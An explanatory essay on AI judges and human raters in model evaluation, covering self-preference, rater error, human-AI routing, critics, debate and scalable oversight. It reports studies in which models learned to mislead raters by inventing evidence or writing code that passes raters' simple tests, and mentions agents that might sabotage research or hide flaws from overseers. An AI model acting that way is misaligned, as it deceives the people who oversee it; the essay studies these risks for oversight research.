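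Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers may be incompetence. A judge that misread a problem while solving it will probably misread it again while grading. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. About half of the earlier self-preference findings they re-examined then lost statistical significance. The question remains open, because they studied older models, and Pombal and colleagues say the bias they found persists after controlling for difficulty. For a developer who trains a model on its own judgments, the cause matters less than the result, since bias and incompetence both reward answers that contain the judge's own mistakes.

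### How human raters go wrong

Human raters disagree even when they are experts with plenty of time. In *EuroExec*, a paper from the company Sovrano AI (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), two business specialists independently ranked six models' answers to each of 413 executive problems. Grading the answers to one problem took about five hours. The specialists put only about two-thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order (a Kendall's tau of 0.34). They agreed somewhat more when using a checklist (a tau of 0.43).

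More careful procedures can reduce such disagreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a dataset of news summaries in which the experts' kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round of rating to 0.71 in the second. The amount of noise in human ratings therefore depends partly on how much a developer is willing to spend on them.

Errors that raters share are more dangerous than individual errors because hiring more raters doesn't average them out. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or sycophantic (agreeing with the user).

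Wen and colleagues set out to show that models learn to exploit such habits under ordinary training. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble human judgment. Thirty-five freelance readers had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. Raters approved the models' outputs more often after the training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one reading experiment, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The reading model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty code that passed the simple tests raters tend to try.

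That well-known result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the 24-point rise is no longer good evidence of how strongly ordinary training has that effect.

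### AI reviews against paid experts

If experts are noisy and easily impressed, an AI might beat them at careful criticism. King and Worthington (2026) tested this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, using 124 draft papers that academics had submitted to a Harvard reviewing service. The service pays outside specialists well for thorough, constructive reports, and 88 per cent of the academics who answered a survey rated the quality of their review high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once with only the human reviewers' instructions and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

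The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They contained no fabricated sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. However, another AI, GPT-5.5, did most of the judging. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company to avoid self-preference, but AI judges may also favour AI writing in general. The researchers therefore had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, checked the reviews' claims against the papers, and asked former editors of major journals to judge a sample blind. The editors also preferred the AI reviews.

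The editors' verdict makes it hard to attribute the result to one model favoring another's output. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one from 2026 in which human reviewers of 119 medical papers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Their own study covers only helpful criticism, because the service tells reviewers not to decide whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal. They also did not measure whether authors who followed the AI's advice wrote better papers. An AI that finds more faults than an expert is a strong candidate for assisting a human rater, but the study does not show that it should also make the final decision.

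Success in reviewing research papers need not carry over to another profession's standards, as a study in law shows. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked three senior law students and three leading models to grade GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges were consistent, but their grades tracked the students' only weakly. The study covered just 22 cases, and its human graders were students, not court judges.

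### Questions without an answer key

A peer reviewer's claim can be checked against the paper, but there is no similar check for whether a chatbot should joke about religion or how bluntly it should discuss a user's weight. Two raters who disagree on such questions may both have read carefully but value different things, so a developer who treats their disagreement as noise discards what it wanted to learn.

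Researchers in pluralistic alignment want models to preserve such differences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this: a model can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would. Participatory alignment also requires that the people a system affects help write its rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a constitution, then trained a model on the result.

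Like Jain and colleagues, these researchers treat people as the source of information about human values. They add that people have a right to a say even if a model could guess their choices.

There is good evidence that models understate how much people disagree. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that an OpenAI model gave more than 99 per cent probability to approving of President Biden, although Americans were deeply divided about him. But the model had been trained on feedback from human raters. Keeping people in the process does not preserve their differences if the developer merges their choices into a single score, as the usual reward model does.

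A panel of AI judges is no substitute for a varied public either. The eight judges in *LLMAdBench* differed from one another, but their patterns of agreement suggested that adding judges did not add independent views. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns what personal information an AI agent may properly share, leading models disagreed substantially about the same cases. When the researchers showed them human annotations of other answers to the same request, the models' judgments moved closer to one another and to the researchers' own labels. The annotations evidently gave the judges information they lacked. The resulting convergence is useful for enforcing a privacy rule but would be a fault in a system meant to represent a divided public.

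A model can predict roughly how people will disagree, as well as which view most of them will hold. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed with each other only 56 per cent of the time, yet an AI judge matched the majority 72 per cent of the time. Its choices also correlated at 0.49 with the share of people who preferred each argument. That accounts for about a quarter of the variation, so the judge predicted the split only roughly.

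Predictions improve greatly when the model has detailed information about each person. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans and had it answer a social survey as each of them. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. For many rating tasks, that accuracy would be good enough to replace asking the same person repeatedly.

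Those predictions relied on some 2,000 hours of interviews, and the researchers could only tell that they were accurate by asking the same people. Views also change, so developers would need new interviews and new checks. The predictions therefore reduce the human input developers need to learn about people's values, but don't eliminate it.

An AI judge that correctly predicts how people would vote does not satisfy the participatory claim, because those people still have not voted. Ordinary human rating doesn't satisfy it either, since crowdworkers who compare answers under a company's instructions represent nobody and cannot change the instructions. Citizens' panels that write and revise the rules would come much closer.

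## Do humans and AI judges together beat the better of the two?

Human and AI judges together sometimes beat the better of the two, but so far only by small margins. In a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, people and an AI judge together scored 1.6 points higher than the AI alone. Two later studies covered a wider range of tasks and found average gains close to zero. Rishub Jain, who had hoped for better results, helped lead all three studies. The results fit earlier evidence from Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, who reviewed 106 experiments in 2024 and found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when the AI was better than the human.

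### Splitting the work by confidence

A simple way to combine people and an AI judge is to use the AI's answer when it is confident and ask people when it isn't. Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Bard gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. Their AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and weigh the evidence. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, taking its most common verdict as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

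The AI judge was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Ordinary online raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7 for the vote, which is still below the AI). But on 280 sentences the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, and there it scored only 60.5 per cent against the human majority's 71.3. The researchers therefore used the human verdicts for those 280. The AI kept the other 1,638, on which it was right about 92.4 per cent of the time, so the combined accuracy was:

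$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} \approx 0.893$$

Adding human ratings produced about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI reached alone. Each of the 280 sentences received 5.5 human ratings on average, and raters completed about 25 ratings an hour. The ratings therefore took about 60 hours of paid work, or about two hours for each extra correct verdict.

The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably overstates the gain. A range of other cut-offs below 74 per cent also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 62 per cent.

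In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long documents, web research and conversations in which a chatbot might be deceiving someone. They dropped one source because the AI judge, OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini, was almost perfect on it. On the 952 remaining questions held back for testing, the AI scored 68.9 per cent, the human majority 49.9 and the best combination 69.3. The combination's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and a study of this size had only about a one-in-twenty chance of detecting an effect that small.

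Combining human and AI judgments could add little, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions. The AI's confidence didn't reveal which questions those were, and on the deception tasks its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers' fitted rules therefore assigned 93 to 99 per cent of questions to the AI. Raters could also consult AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the human answers weren't purely human.

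### How much a perfect choice would gain

A combination can fail because people have nothing to add, or because nobody can tell when to listen to them. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, separated these explanations with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters and models judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. The researchers defined two quantities:

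$$\Omega = P(\text{human right, AI wrong}) \qquad R = P(\text{human wrong, AI right})$$

They call Ω the opportunity, because using the human answer on those items corrects an error, and *R* the risk, because using it there introduces one. A router is a rule that chooses between the human and AI answers for each item. An oracle router is a hypothetical router that picks a correct answer whenever the human or the AI has one, so its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus Ω.

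Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3 per cent of items, and a vote of three people was right on 62.5 per cent. Only the human vote was right on 12.7 per cent of items (the opportunity), so an oracle router, which always picks the correct judge when the two disagree, would have scored 78.0 per cent. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent (the risk), so a router that settled disagreements by tossing a coin would have done worse than Sonnet alone. To improve on Sonnet, a router has to choose the human vote on more of the items where only the vote is right than of those where only Sonnet is right.

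The routers that Shi and colleagues built mostly failed to beat the better of the human and AI judges. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That signal is too weak when the model is often wrong with full confidence. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that people had judged correctly, and a router that relied on this consistency chose Sonnet's answer every time.

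Pairing Sonnet with unassisted people gained 0.9 points across all 3,163 test items, mostly on questions about facts and cultural knowledge. The gain was larger on one set of factual questions, where Sonnet scored 81 per cent, people 80 and the combination about 86. However, Google's Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 89 per cent on those questions, so a developer would have gained more by switching models than by adding people.

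| Tasks | AI alone | Human majority | Combined, without assistance | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | – |
| Mixed tasks, 952 test questions | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Safety tasks, 3,163 test items (Sonnet) | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | 79.1% |

In principle, pairing a model with people still works better than pairing it with a second model. Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same items, and a perfect choice between their answers would have scored 74.9 per cent, compared with 78 to 79 per cent for a perfect choice between either model's answers and people's. This is the best evidence so far that people contribute something another model doesn't. On reports about insider trading, for instance, Sonnet labelled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly, while people made the reverse mistake on two.

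How much people could correct depends heavily on which tasks the researchers picked. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, and the most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that models were already close to perfect on it. On one rejected test, finding hidden backdoors in code, a model scored 95.8 per cent. The 12.7 per cent figure therefore applies to tasks that are hard for models, and people would have much less to correct on many ordinary checking jobs.

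### When AI help makes raters worse

Assisting raters could increase the potential gain from combining them with AI judges by making people more accurate on the items they receive. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of assistance on 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, with separate raters for each form. Individual raters without help were right 67.3 per cent of the time. Only one form of assistance improved on this significantly, raising accuracy to 73.3 per cent. It gave raters the AI's search results and selected quotations but withheld its reasoning and verdict.

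Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when the AI was right, up from 71 per cent without help, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce this over-reliance. Raters who saw only the evidence improved from 71 to 79 per cent when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

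With enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote, the combined accuracy of people and AI on all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain part of that rise, because the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part again. In a later round with practised raters, the combination scored 90.3 per cent without assistance and 90.5 per cent with evidence, a negligible difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall in that later round. Dividing the sentences between people and AI therefore has firmer support than assisting the people, because their need for help changed during the project.

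Both later studies found the same asymmetry between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues showed raters the AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on questions where it was unsure. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7, though the accuracy of their majority vote rose only from 35.2 to 38.5. Individual accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong. The researchers also had the AI split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with factual research but failed completely at detecting deception, because the AI asked people about the content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously.

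When raters in Shi and colleagues' study saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of all items, so the share of all items that raters got right and Sonnet got wrong, which is the opportunity for raters to improve on Sonnet, fell from 12.7 to about 7.1 per cent. A version of the subtask method had a similar effect with Gemini, although it raised overall accuracy by two percentage points. The study's records don't show whether raters were assigned to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of the fall.

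Sonnet's advice could look reasonable even when it was wrong. In one example from the experiment, a user had asked a chatbot whether music can harm hormone levels, and raters had to guess which of two replies the user preferred. The replies were nearly identical, but one ended by asking about a movie. Three unassisted raters correctly chose the reply with the movie question. Sonnet told the three assisted raters that the question seemed out of place, and all three chose the other reply. The earlier conversation, which nobody in the experiment could see, may have explained the question.

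### Critics and debate

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and raters who read the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws. The models also seemed to recognise flaws that they didn't mention, which limits how much a rater can learn from them. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. Reviewers working with CriticGPT improved on the AI alone by reporting fewer imaginary bugs, but they caught about the same number of real ones.

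Debate gives the judge criticism from both sides, which should protect against one persuasive wrong answer, but its measured benefit depends on what researchers compare it with. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues, human judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read. They were 84 per cent accurate after two people who could read it debated the answer, and 74 per cent accurate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024 and reported 88 per cent accuracy for human judges and 76 per cent for model judges, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. In both experiments the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones, debate beat a single adviser, but on tasks without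 hidden information it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

A single adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Real models usually give their best answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, say they know of no published test in which an oversight method beat this more realistic baseline with human judges and a frontier model. In their preliminary experiment, GPT-3.5 alone scored 75 per cent, people who chatted with it scored 69, and people who also read a short debate scored 73.

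The UK government's AI Security Institute studies what debate would need in order to support a safety argument. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues there sketched such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Under their proposal, the company would train the agent through debate until honesty was its best strategy, and keep training it during use. Institute researchers have also designed a form of debate meant to stop a dishonest model from hiding a flaw in an argument too large for its opponent to search.

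These designs give people only small questions to judge, but their answers still have to be reliable. Errors that people share are a particular danger, because a debater can learn to steer every argument towards a question that people consistently get wrong. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and one of the inventors of debate, has identified such errors as a weak point.

### Is checking easier than producing?

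Assisted oversight depends on people being able to check work they couldn't have produced. OpenAI stated this assumption in 2022, when it described evaluating alignment research as substantially easier than doing it. An early experiment seemed to support the idea. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better on two tests than they or the model did alone.

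Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations and found a less encouraging explanation for the result on one of the two tests, which covered factual knowledge. Participants were most accurate when they didn't question the model at all, and each further exchange was associated with lower odds of a correct answer. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy beats either the person or the model alone when each can answer questions the other can't, but people using it won't catch the model's errors on questions that only the model can answer. The pattern didn't appear on the other test, where people had too little time to read a long story.

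Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received AI-written questions to guide their research. The two groups were 73 and 74 per cent accurate, while GPT-4's answers were 75 per cent accurate, so accepting every answer would have worked as well. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong. One participant wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". People who don't know a field can easily assume an answer is right because they found nothing that contradicts it.

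Checking is easier when an error leaves signs that a non-expert or a program can recognise. Anthropic has published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. A proof checker tests every step, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Legal advice has no such checker, and people can miss a plausible error in it even after 20 minutes of honest effort.

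### Correcting the average

Developers don't always need the right verdict on every item. To report how often a model's answers are acceptable, they need only an accurate average. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, adapts a method from the statistics of missing data for this purpose. An AI judge rates all *N* answers, people rate a random sample of *n*, and the sample corrects the AI's average. In its simplest form:

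$$\text{corrected average} = \overline{\text{AI}}_{N} + \overline{(\text{human} - \text{AI})}_{n}$$

Suppose the AI approves 80 per cent of 2,000 answers, but in the sample its approval rate is six points higher than people's. The corrected figure is 74 per cent. Because people rate a random sample, a biased AI judge doesn't bias the result. A judge that predicts human ratings poorly only makes it less precise. If *R*² is the share of variation in human ratings that the AI's ratings explain, the corrected average is as precise as one from *n\** human ratings alone when:

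$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right)(1 - R^2)\right]$$

With an *R*² of 0.70, 2,000 AI ratings and 65 human ratings match the precision of 200 human ratings. With an *R*² of 0.25, a developer would still need about 154 human ratings. Even at 0.70, the developer needs at least 60 human ratings to match that precision, however many AI ratings are added. Kim also recommends using more of the human ratings on the kinds of question where the AI predicts human ratings poorly.

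This is a cheap, well-founded way to keep people involved in testing models, but it has a narrower use than hybrid judging. It doesn't identify which of the other 1,935 ratings are wrong, so it can't clean the labels for training. It also treats human ratings as the truth, so any error that people share remains in the corrected average.

There is little public evidence that leading developers routinely use any of the more ambitious methods. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that there is no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its human trainers' work, and companies may do more than they publish. Bodkin and colleagues worry more about volume, since AI already writes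 at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the fact-checking experiment, people handled about one item in seven, and it would be very hard to find enough people to handle that share at the scale of these companies' code.
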